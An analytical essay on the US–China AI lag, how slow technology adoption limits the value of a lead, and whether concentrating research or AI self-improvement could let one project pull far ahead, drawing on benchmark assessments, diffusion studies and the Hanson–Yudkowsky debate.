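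| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and American models | General | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and closed models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and closed models, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the variation comes from the method. Epoch AI's estimate of four months uses the generous 5% rule, and it rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the older model. Open-weight models are also 8 points behind on the index in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI has found that the best models gain about 14 points a year, so 8 points would take about seven months. OpenAI took eight and a half months to improve by that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

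The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro put it level with American models about two months older, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months older. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, but have much less chance to do this with private ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post analyzing 17 benchmarks, also found a larger gap on private benchmarks, where open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones.

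Assessments of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 differed widely on how close it was to the best American models. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was much less favorable. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The assessment covered only hacking, so K3 may have been closer to the leaders in other skills.

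The gap seems wider on long tasks. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months before it. In the simulated networks, where it had to plan and carry out many steps, it performed like a model almost seven months older. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than short tasks.

It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so the lag on its tests had shrunk. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag grew slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026.

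A lag in months can also hide a large gap in capability. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found in June 2026 that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index published by the firm Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. But the best closed model had already reached 60. The 3.4 months measures how long ago a closed model first reached GLM-5.2's level, not how long an open-weight model will need to get from 51 to 60. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put K3 at least four months behind and probably six. He thought the lag had shrunk in months, but that each month now contained more progress.

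### Do AI leads erode quickly?

Abiri argues that rivals catch up, so governments should not give up safety rules in the hope of winning a lasting advantage. His main evidence comes from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024.

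These figures exaggerate how far China had caught up. Once the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, a follower can score almost as well even if it is much less capable. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics competitions, where both scored 95% or higher. But on a private test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

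A more basic difficulty is that "erode" can mean that rivals match a particular capability or that they close the overall lead. Suppose a leader is seven months ahead and both sides improve at the same pace. In seven months the rival will be able to do everything the leader can do today, but the leader will still be seven months ahead. This is close to what has happened in AI. Epoch AI found that American companies had built every model at the frontier of its index since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four.

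Later measurements don't show the performance gap disappearing either. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap on Chatbot Arena had fallen to 1.7% more than a year earlier, but the two measures differ, so their figures can't be combined into a single trend.

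Abiri is more convincing when he argues that America's greater resources have given it a smaller lead than one might expect. By his figures, the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion, yet China lags by only months. He attributes this partly to American chip controls, which he thinks pushed Chinese developers to use their computing power more efficiently.

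That argument looks weaker after the events of November 2026. If the reports about Moonshot and Z.AI are accurate, Chinese developers had kept up partly by renting American chips and learning from American models, and both were getting harder. The speed of imitation in 2024 and 2025 may therefore not predict its speed once leaders and governments try harder to stop it. Abiri's claim that rivals can match a given AI capability within months is well supported, at least for the years since 2023, but his further claim that the leader's advantage soon disappears is not well supported.

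### What public scores leave out

All these estimates compare models that outsiders have been able to test. Epoch AI points out that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. It lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, for example, and gives it no score. If a leader uses a model internally for three months before releasing it and a follower releases its own at once, a measured lag of six months means an actual lag of nine. Followers may hold models back too, which would bring the measured and actual lags closer together. Outsiders can seldom tell which side is holding back more.

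A model that a company keeps private is also harder to imitate. Rivals cannot distil it through a public service or buy access to test what it can do, and they may not know that it exists. They can still learn about it from former employees or by theft. But the company gives up the revenue from selling access, so secrecy is most attractive when the model is more valuable inside the company, for instance because it speeds up research.

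A follower that matched a leader's model by training on its answers would still be behind the leader in research. Developing a better model takes many experiments, most of which fail, and people who can tell which results to pursue. The follower would have some of the leader's results but little of the experience that produced them.

Computing power matters even if the models are identical. If two laboratories had the same model weights but one had ten times as many chips, their models would get the same score on any benchmark. The larger laboratory, however, could run ten times as many copies of the model as research assistants, or ten times as many experiments of the same size. It could also train a successor that the smaller laboratory lacked the chips to train.

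## How slow adoption reduces the value of a lead

A laboratory or country with the best model and the most chips still has to put them to work. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay by looking at factories. A steam engine drove a factory's machines through a long rotating shaft, so the machines had to stand where the shaft could reach them. Many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor, left everything else as it was and gained little. The large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

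The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor retell this history in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too. If they are right, a lead of a few months in building AI may never produce a wide gap in its use.

### Why adoption takes time

A new technology often needs other investments before it is very useful. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo give the example of the car in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, which needed roads, petrol stations and repair shops. Makers of lithography tools had the same problem when chipmakers were waiting for a new resist, but a whole country may have to wait for thousands of such investments at once.

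Organisations also have to change how they work. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argues that many corporate AI projects stall because managers add AI to existing routines without deciding who is responsible for its mistakes. Employees then have to judge for themselves when to rely on the AI, and most dislike that uncertainty.

Regulation can hold back the benefits of a technology even when everyone wants it. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) imagines AI producing ten times as many good ideas for drugs. He points out that patients would still have to wait for the US drug regulator to approve the drugs.

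Users also need reasons to trust a technology, and sometimes they are right to hesitate. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

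In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) describes early "hype periods", when people think a technology works better than it does, and later "trust gaps", when it works better than they think. A hype period can lead to accidents, while a trust gap delays adoption for no good reason.

Because of these obstacles, adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then slowing again as the last users adopt. The economist Zvi Griliches found this pattern in a 1957 study of how farmers in the American Midwest took up hybrid maize. One explanation is that users differ, so those with most to gain adopt first. Another is that people learn from those who have already adopted. Adoption is then slow at first because there are few adopters to learn from, and it slows again once few people are left to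 adopt.

### What a one-year lead is worth

Suppose two countries adopt a technology along the same S-curve, with one of them L years ahead. In the usual version, the logistic curve, the share of potential users who have adopted by time t is

1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where m is the time at which half have adopted and k sets the speed. If adoption takes T years to rise from 10% to 90%, then k = 4.39/T.

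The gap in use is widest when the leader is as far above 50% as the follower is below it. The leader passed its halfway point L/2 years ago and the follower will reach its own in L/2 years, which makes the gap

tanh(kL/4)

The function tanh is close to its input when the input is small, and it never exceeds 1. For a lead much shorter than T, the largest gap is therefore about 1.1 × L/T. A one-year lead gives these results:

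| Years from 10% to 90% adoption | Largest gap in use | How long the gap stays above half its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.5 percentage points | 16 years |
| 5 | 22 percentage points | 4 years |
| 2 | 50 percentage points | Just under 2 years |

When adoption takes two years, the leader has reached 75% adoption while the follower is at 25%. When it takes twenty years, they are at about 53% and 47%, and a visitor would find it hard to tell which country was ahead.

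The leader's total advantage is the same in all three cases. The follower reaches every level of use exactly one year after the leader, so the area between the curves equals one year of full use. If full use is worth £100 billion a year, and partial use a proportionate amount, the leader ends up £100 billion ahead however long adoption takes. With two-year adoption, the leader gains up to £50 billion a year more than the follower. With twenty-year adoption, its extra gain never exceeds £5.5 billion a year but lasts much longer.

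Slow adoption matters most to a leader that needs a large gap at one moment, for example to win a war. If victory required a 20-point gap in use, a one-year lead would be enough only if adoption took less than about five and a half years. A 50-point gap requires a lead half as long as the adoption time, so a country whose adoption takes twenty years would need to be ten years ahead. A leader that only wants to accumulate wealth loses much less from slow adoption, because it still gets the gains eventually.

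Slow adoption delays the leader's gains, and something may interrupt them. If a better technology makes the current one obsolete when the leader has reached 50% adoption, the leader will have collected slightly less than half of its total advantage.

The example also assumes that the follower adopts at the leader's pace. Suppose instead that the leader takes twenty years to go from 10% to 90%, and that the follower reaches 10% a year later but needs only fifteen. The follower overtakes after about four years, when both countries are at 21%. The leader is never ahead by more than about 2.4 points, while the follower later leads by as much as 13. A modest difference in adoption speed can therefore matter more than a year's head start.

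Suarez and Lanzolla argue, however, that when companies sell to the same customers, a slow market can help a pioneer serve most of the new buyers.

### How long countries have taken

Historically, countries have taken up new technologies slowly. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster. Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average delay of 41 years. The delay was 117 years for spindles, 49 for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet.

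The shortest delay was two years, for 4G mobile networks, but Fink and colleagues counted the people a network covered, whether or not they used it. A telephone company can cover a city before anyone there has changed how they work, so the two-year figure is weak evidence of fast adoption. Some other recent technologies spread slowly. Solar power took an average of 56 years and electric cars took 37.

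These delays measure how long a technology took to arrive in a country. They are not estimates of T, because a country can adopt a technology early and then use it sparingly. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that over two centuries the gap in adoption delays between poor and rich countries narrowed, while the gap in how widely they used the technologies grew. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use a technology on average about 53% as intensively as advanced ones do.

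A difference of that kind makes the S-curve example less reliable. In the example, the follower always catches up because both countries approach 100%. If the follower levels off at half the leader's use, part of the gap is permanent and the leader's total advantage keeps growing. The logistic curve also describes only the share of people or firms that have adopted a technology, so someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts the same as someone who uses it all day. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the curve fits much less well when researchers also count how heavily each adopter uses the technology.

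Comin and his colleagues also found that countries that adopt one technology widely tend to adopt others widely too. Some countries therefore seem to be better at adoption in general, which would give them an advantage even in technologies that other countries invented.

### How great powers rose

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries became the leading economic powers by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, through their whole economies, more than by inventing them first. Ding explains in the China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that nearly every industry can use a general-purpose technology, so a country that confines it to a few advanced companies misses most of the benefit.

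Ding examines three industrial revolutions and disputes the view that a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals and some other new science-based industries, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to American success in spreading machine tools and the manufacture of interchangeable parts, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In his account, a country that wants to spread a technology needs many competent engineers more than it needs a few brilliant ones.

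Ding uses Japan as an example of a country that led in new industries without overtaking its rival. Wellisz (2024) writes in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan's strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the world's leading economy. Ding argues that Japan fell short because American businesses used computers more widely.

The Japanese case supports Ding's theory best, because one country dominated the new industries while another spread the technology. Britain was both an early inventor and a wide user in the first industrial revolution, so either invention or adoption could explain its rise. Even the Japanese case has other explanations. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, and its property and stock markets crashed around 1990. Abundant land and minerals and a huge domestic market may also have helped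 the United States rise in the nineteenth century. With only three revolutions to compare, it is hard to tell how much adoption contributed.

In Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025), two analysts draw the same lesson for AI. They think the United States has become too preoccupied with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas, while China concentrates on steady improvement and wide adoption. They want the United States to put more effort into practical uses. By the arithmetic above, China could be seven months behind in building models and still lead in using them if it adopted them somewhat faster than the United States did.

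### The aircraft carrier

Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, about four years before the American and Japanese navies had one. The Royal Navy was then the world's best battleship navy, and it saw the carrier mainly as a way to launch aircraft that could spot targets for battleships. The Americans and Japanese had less invested in battleships and came to treat the carrier as a floating airfield that could attack on its own, a use that transformed naval warfare in the Second World War.

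Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, uses the case to illustrate his theory of adoption capacity. In this theory, how a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The money required depends on the price of the equipment and on whether civilian industry is already developing the technology. The organisational change is greatest when an innovation alters what a military thinks its main job is or threatens the status of its senior officers. For example, an admiral who has spent a career on battleships has good reason to see carriers as mere support for them.

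An expensive weapon isn't always hard for a military to adopt. Albert Chavez's review of Horowitz's 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, describes nuclear weapons as very expensive but relatively easy to absorb. Aircraft carriers are expensive too, but they also require a navy to learn how to launch and recover aircraft at sea and coordinate them with other ships. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier operations and failed. By 2018, China had been working on them for two decades and was only beginning to do them well.

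Most countries didn't try to adopt carrier warfare, and many bought submarines and anti-ship missiles instead. The United States, the first country to use carriers well, therefore kept its lead for generations. Britain had invented the carrier but gained little from its lead because it was slow to adopt the technology itself.

A country can gain an advantage by using a technology better, even if it has no lead in the technology itself. In the mid-nineteenth century, every European country acquired railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them to move and direct an army quickly, and others then reorganised their armies to do the same.

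Attachment to battleships cannot fully explain the difference between the two navies in carrier aviation, however. Britain's navy did not control its own aircraft for most of the period between the wars, because the government had given them to the new Royal Air Force. *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997) examines technological and operational reasons for the difference as well as organisational ones.

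Japan is an imperfect example of successful adoption. According to Breaking Defense (2023), Japan's naval hierarchy also undervalued carriers compared with battleships, and the country produced only seven carriers in 1942 and 1943 while the United States produced ninety. American industry was so much larger that Japan would have fallen behind whatever its admirals believed. The US Navy did not fully understand the carrier at first either, and an article in Military Strategy Magazine describes its carrier force as fragile and unsure of its methods until it learned from combat.

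Horowitz expects AI to meet similar resistance when it threatens established roles. Project Maven, an American programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, was fairly easy to introduce because it didn't threaten any high-status job. The US military declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier without a pilot. Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance, as the drone threatened a high-status job.

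### Will AI spread slowly?

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms decide to use them, and finally organisations, laws and habits change to allow wide use. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in AI models does not produce an equally sudden change in the economy.

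In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think the limits on the speed of adoption are strictest where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. AlphaZero, an AI that trained by playing against itself, learned in a few hours to play chess better than any human, but self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because developers have to test each improvement carefully on real roads.

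Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so an AI system cannot learn how a particular hospital or factory works from documents alone. The people there have to teach it or let it learn on the job, and each organisation may have to repeat the process. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all this would remain true however fast AI methods improved.

Cowen reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In some kinds of work, the weakest contributor determines the quality of the result. Once AI is better than the people it works with, he argues, improving it further adds little because the people limit the result. He also points out that slow-changing sectors such as government make up a large share of the economy. Cowen still expects AI to spread faster than electricity did, and guesses that it will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth.

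Factories had to be redesigned around electric motors, but *Lab vs. Life*, an essay that examines Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions, raises the possibility that a sufficiently capable AI system might fit itself into an existing job. It adds that society may not have to wait for slow organisations to change. A new company or a lightly regulated country could adopt AI quickly and take business from those that hesitate. The speed of adoption depends largely on whether the obstacle is reorganising, which AI could make easier, or something like a clinical trial, in which patients need time to respond to a drug.

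Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. S-curves support part of this objection, because use is low at the start of every such curve, whether it takes two years or forty. Low use alone therefore doesn't show that adoption will be slow. How fast use is growing is more informative.

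### How fast people and firms are adopting AI

Consumers have taken up AI quickly. By May 2026, 62% of people in the United States said they used generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like), according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* The figure was 40% in August 2024, according to an earlier survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Personal computers had reached only 20% adoption three years after the first mass-market models.

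Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such comparisons count people who have tried AI rather than how much they use it. A personal computer was a large purchase, but anyone can try a chatbot for free. The same 40% of adults used AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The survey's estimate of the effect on labour productivity is between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. That amounts to a 25% gain during the hours when people used AI, but those hours are too few for the gain to make much difference to the economy.

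The follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), makes the same argument. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. But the guide also reports that use of these models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the type of model automatically. That evidence points the other way, because millions of people began using the reasoning models without retraining or a new office layout once they no longer had to choose from a menu.

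Firms are further behind. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study on the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) website, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Large firms were more likely to use it, so the figure rises to 32% when firms are weighted by employment. More than half of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer functions, most often including sales and marketing.

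Another NBER study put the share of firms using AI at around 70%. Such estimates depend heavily on whom researchers ask and what they count as use. According to *NBER Study Finds "No Productivity Impact" from AI So Far* (2026), executives in the survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and more than 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. AI can still help the people who use it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites studies that found gains of 14% to 15% in customer support and 26% in software development. Computers were also slow to show up clearly in the economic data, taking 15 years according to a Goldman Sachs economist in Lichtenberg's *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (2026).

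The firms surveyed in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* expected adoption to rise from 18% to 22% within six months. If they were right, and if adoption follows a logistic curve towards 100%, it will take about nine years to go from 10% to 90%. Adoption among individuals rose from 40% to 62% in 21 months, which implies almost the same pace if the two surveys are comparable, so individuals may simply be further along the curve than firms.

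At that pace, a one-year lead would produce a gap in use of at most 12 or 13 percentage points. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, and a lead of that length would produce a gap of about 7 points if both countries adopted equally fast. These figures are rough because the estimate for firms rests on two data points, one of them a forecast, and any use of AI counts as adoption. If firms need many more years to use AI heavily, the gap in heavy use will be smaller still.

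### When the developer is the user

A laboratory that uses AI in its own research does not have to wait for the rest of society to adopt it. It can give a new model to its researchers months before customers see it. The researchers already know how to work with AI, and no regulator has to approve each use. If a laboratory took six months to go from 10% to 90% use of a new model in its own work, a lead of only three months would put it 50 percentage points ahead of a rival that followed the same path.

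Self-improving AI is the most serious difficulty for the argument from slow adoption, because the evidence on factories, navies and households is about users who are separate from the inventor. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. They argue that powerful AI would still face obstacles in the outside world that better technical design cannot remove. The trading firm Citadel Securities, quoted in *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), makes the related point that AI's ability to improve itself does not make institutions adopt it any faster. But a laboratory that cares mainly about building a better model can put off dealing with those institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

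But research has bottlenecks too. When AI speeds up the early stages of a project, later ones such as testing and checking can hold it up. If a project takes five months of planning and analysis and five months of experiments, and AI makes that first part ten times faster, the project still takes five and a half months, so the laboratory works slightly less than twice as fast. A biologist may have to wait for cells to grow, whereas an AI researcher can run most experiments on a computer and finish them sooner with more chips.

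## How much is gained by concentrating research in one project

A laboratory with ten times as many researchers and chips as a rival may not make discoveries ten times as fast. Several of its researchers may try the same idea without knowing it, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Gains from concentration are the extra progress from putting researchers and computing power in one project instead of several. If these gains are small, a leader with far more resources than its rivals may be only slightly faster.

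Suppose a project's speed of research depends on its resources (researchers and chips, growing in proportion) raised to a power λ, the Greek letter lambda:

speed ∝ resources^λ

If λ is 1, a project with ten times the resources works ten times as fast. If λ is 0.5, it works 3.2 times as fast, and if λ is 0.3, only twice as fast. If λ is above 1, each researcher in a big project achieves more than a researcher in a small one.

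Now suppose one project has 30% of the world's resources and ten rivals have 7% each. If no two projects ever make the same discovery, the leader's share of all discoveries is

0.3^λ / (0.3^λ + 10 × 0.07^λ)

| λ | Speed with ten times the resources | Leader's speed compared with one rival's | Leader's share of discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 times | 1.5 times | 13% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 2.1 times | 17% |
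| 1 | 10 times | 4.3 times | 30% |
| 1.15 | 14 times | 5.3 times | 35% |

At λ = 0.5, the leader has 30% of the resources but makes only about 17% of the discoveries. It still makes discoveries twice as fast as any single rival, which matters if the rivals keep secrets from each other.

### Duplicated work

The 17% depends on the assumption that separate projects never repeat each other's work. If all the world's researchers worked in one project, their speed on this scale would be 1. At λ = 0.5, the speeds of the eleven separate projects add up to 3.2. The assumption therefore has the odd implication that the world could triple its rate of discovery by breaking up the single project, with the same researchers and chips.

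That could be true if big organisations waste most of their effort on meetings and internal politics. But λ may instead be low because researchers keep having the same ideas, and moving the researchers to different companies would not stop that. Secrecy would make the duplication worse, since researchers can ask colleagues, but not competitors, whether an idea has already failed.

If duplication is the only reason λ is 0.5, the eleven projects together cannot discover more than the single project would have. The leader works at 55% of the single project's speed, so it knows at least 55% of everything the eleven have discovered. Each rival knows at least 26%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the projects know many of the same things. In the extreme case, every project works through the same ideas in the same order, so the leader makes every discovery first and a rival takes about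 25 months to learn what the leader learned in 12.

The truth is probably between these cases, so 17% likely understates the leader's position at λ = 0.5. The leader would do better still if it kept its own discoveries secret while reading everyone else's, as in a model by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

Rescher's law, an old regularity in the history of science, is a weak reason to expect a low λ. As Sandberg describes it in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the number of first-rate findings grows only with the logarithm of total investment. Raising total spending from £10 million to £100 million would therefore produce only as many new first-rate findings as raising it from £1 million to £10 million. The reason is weak because the law describes science as a whole over time, and the easiest discoveries usually come first. Later spending would then achieve less however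 people divided it between projects.

### What cities suggest

Studies of cities, however, suggest that concentration brings gains. According to Sandberg, measures of wealth and innovation grow faster than a city's population, in proportion to population^β with β above 1. Infrastructure grows more slowly than population, so a big city needs less of it per person.

The exponents vary a good deal. *Urban scaling and the regional divide* found exponents of about 1.13 for property tax and 1.20 for company turnover in Sweden. *Urban geography and scaling of contemporary Indian cities* found about 1.53 for patents. With an exponent of 1.15, a city with ten times as many people produces 14 times as much, or 41% more per person. With an exponent of 1.53, it produces 34 times as many patents.

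*On Scaling of Scientific Knowledge Production in U.S. Metropolitan Areas* lists several advantages of working near other researchers, such as sharing infrastructure and finding partners and staff more cheaply. A large research project might have some of the same advantages.

The result for innovation, however, depends on which cities are counted. *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* found that patents rose faster than population across cities of more than 10,000 people. With a cut-off of 50,000, the data were compatible with patents rising in proportion to population. Ambitious and well-educated people also move to big cities, so part of the difference may come from who lives there. The same problem arises with Samsung as a first mover, because it was both early and unusually capable.

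A city is also a poor model of a single project. It contains many organisations, which compete, hire each other's staff and pick up each other's ideas. If several AI laboratories in one city learn from each other this way, they can benefit from being close together without merging. City scaling is therefore better evidence for locating researchers near each other than for putting them under one management.

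In the urban growth model that Sandberg describes, a city with β above 1 would grow infinitely large in a finite time if it never ran out of resources. The researchers who proposed the model expect the city to hit a resource limit and shrink unless an innovation lifts the limit. To keep growing, the city needs these innovations at ever shorter intervals. A growing AI project could run into similar limits on chips or electricity.

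### Can one centre direct more research?

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could know enough to run an economy, because people have much useful local knowledge that they cannot easily pass on. A research director has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since someone who ran a failed experiment may have a good hunch about what went wrong and never write it down.

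Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that advanced AI weakens Hayek's case for decentralized decision-making because it can turn unwritten know-how into data that headquarters can collect, and can process far more data than a human manager could. They expect bigger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, for example a café chain and the people who run two of its cafés. Everyone decides how much effort to put in before they bargain over the proceeds, so owning a café gives a person more reason to invest in it. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which multiplies the value of a manager's effort by c. If a manager owns a café, they can walk away with it, and their effort is then worth a fraction α of what it would be worth in partnership with headquarters.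 Central ownership is more efficient whenever

c > 1 + 3α

If a manager's effort would be worth 20% as much alone, coordination is sure to justify central ownership if it raises the value of that effort by more than 60%. If the effort would be worth nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough.

This holds only if headquarters can obtain the local knowledge. If only the managers can have it, local ownership is always better in the model. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig claim that AI can make this knowledge transferable, which would meet the condition for central ownership.

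The model is about who should own things and does not include an estimate of λ. But it suggests how AI could raise λ within a project. An AI system that had read the records of every experiment in a laboratory could tell a researcher that a colleague had already tried the same idea. It could not read a rival's records, so two projects would go on duplicating each other's work. The director of a single project may, however, commit everyone to an approach that turns out to be wrong, a disadvantage the model leaves out. Separate companies are more likely to try different approaches, as firms do in a new industry before it settles on a dominant design.

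### The Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected many projects to grow together, though not slowly. In work that Sandberg summarises, Hanson found that the world economy had doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. A further hundredfold increase in the growth rate would cut the doubling time to about three weeks.

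Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about where progress in AI comes from. Hanson thought it came mainly from many small improvements and a large store of knowledge, which no single team could produce. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff wrote down common-sense facts for a computer by hand. Yudkowsky thought a few insights into how intelligence works could matter far more. He pointed out that humans and chimpanzees have similar brains and separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans build cities and go to the Moon.

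Later events gave some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Language models learned most of their facts from text, without anyone entering them by hand, and they did so with one general design, the transformer. That fits Yudkowsky's view of insight better than Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc. But Google published the transformer, so the insight did not give one project a lasting lead. The companies that built on it also needed enormous amounts of data and computing power, and years of smaller improvements.

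Hanson also expected projects to copy, buy and sell each other's improvements, and those that shared to do better than those that worked alone. Yudkowsky doubted that one AI system could easily use parts of another with a different design. Chinese developers' average lag of seven months supports Hanson, at least for the abilities of finished models. The methods behind those models spread less freely, and a project needs them to improve its models further.

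Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most deeply about self-improvement. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose laboratory developed the mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and so on. The tools were brilliant, but his team did not take over the computer industry. Yudkowsky replied that the loop had been too weak because better tools did not change the researchers' brains, whereas an AI that improved its own design would improve the system doing the design work.

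Yudkowsky compared a project's improvements to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.99 more, the process dies out after about 100 in total, but if each leads to 1.01 more, it keeps growing. A small difference between two projects could therefore have very large effects if it put one above 1 and the other below. Hanson looked instead at the arrival of farming and industry, whose pioneers gained a great deal without taking over the world. He thought better communication had made each transition less unequal than the one before.

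Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on both strong feedback and slow imitation. If AI improved itself quickly but rivals copied each improvement within days, all the projects would accelerate together. If nobody could copy the leader but its improvements did not feed back into its research, it would keep its lead without necessarily pulling away. Hanson could therefore be wrong about self-improvement and still be right that no single project would dominate.

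### When researchers can be copied

A human researcher takes decades to raise and educate, and a project can hire only people who already exist. Once a laboratory has trained an AI researcher, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. Sandberg concludes from his survey of growth models that very rapid growth is likely if the capacity to do skilled work becomes cheap to copy.

Copying might raise λ, since every copy starts with the same knowledge and needs less explanation from the others. It might also lower λ, since identical copies working on the same problem tend to try the same things.

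The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published a model of this process in 1985. In his model, money buys computing power, which adds AI researchers to the human ones. The more researchers there are, the faster the price of computing power falls. In Sandberg's example, growth becomes infinite in less than five years. With a tenth of the spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Infinite growth is impossible, so the model must break down before then. Even so, a hundredfold difference in spending makes less than a fivefold difference in time. The model treats all the world's researchers as one group, but a project that spends much more than its rivals might also find that its speed increases by a much smaller factor than its spending.

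A software intelligence explosion would be a feedback loop in which AI improved its own software faster and faster, even with a fixed stock of chips. Sandberg's survey includes a simple equation for growth of this kind, where X is the level of knowledge:

rate of growth of X = g × X^φ

φ describes how strongly a project's past progress speeds up its future progress, while λ is used to compare projects of different sizes at one moment. When φ is 1, each doubling of X takes the same time. When φ is 1.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, all later doublings together take less than two and a half years. When φ is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before.

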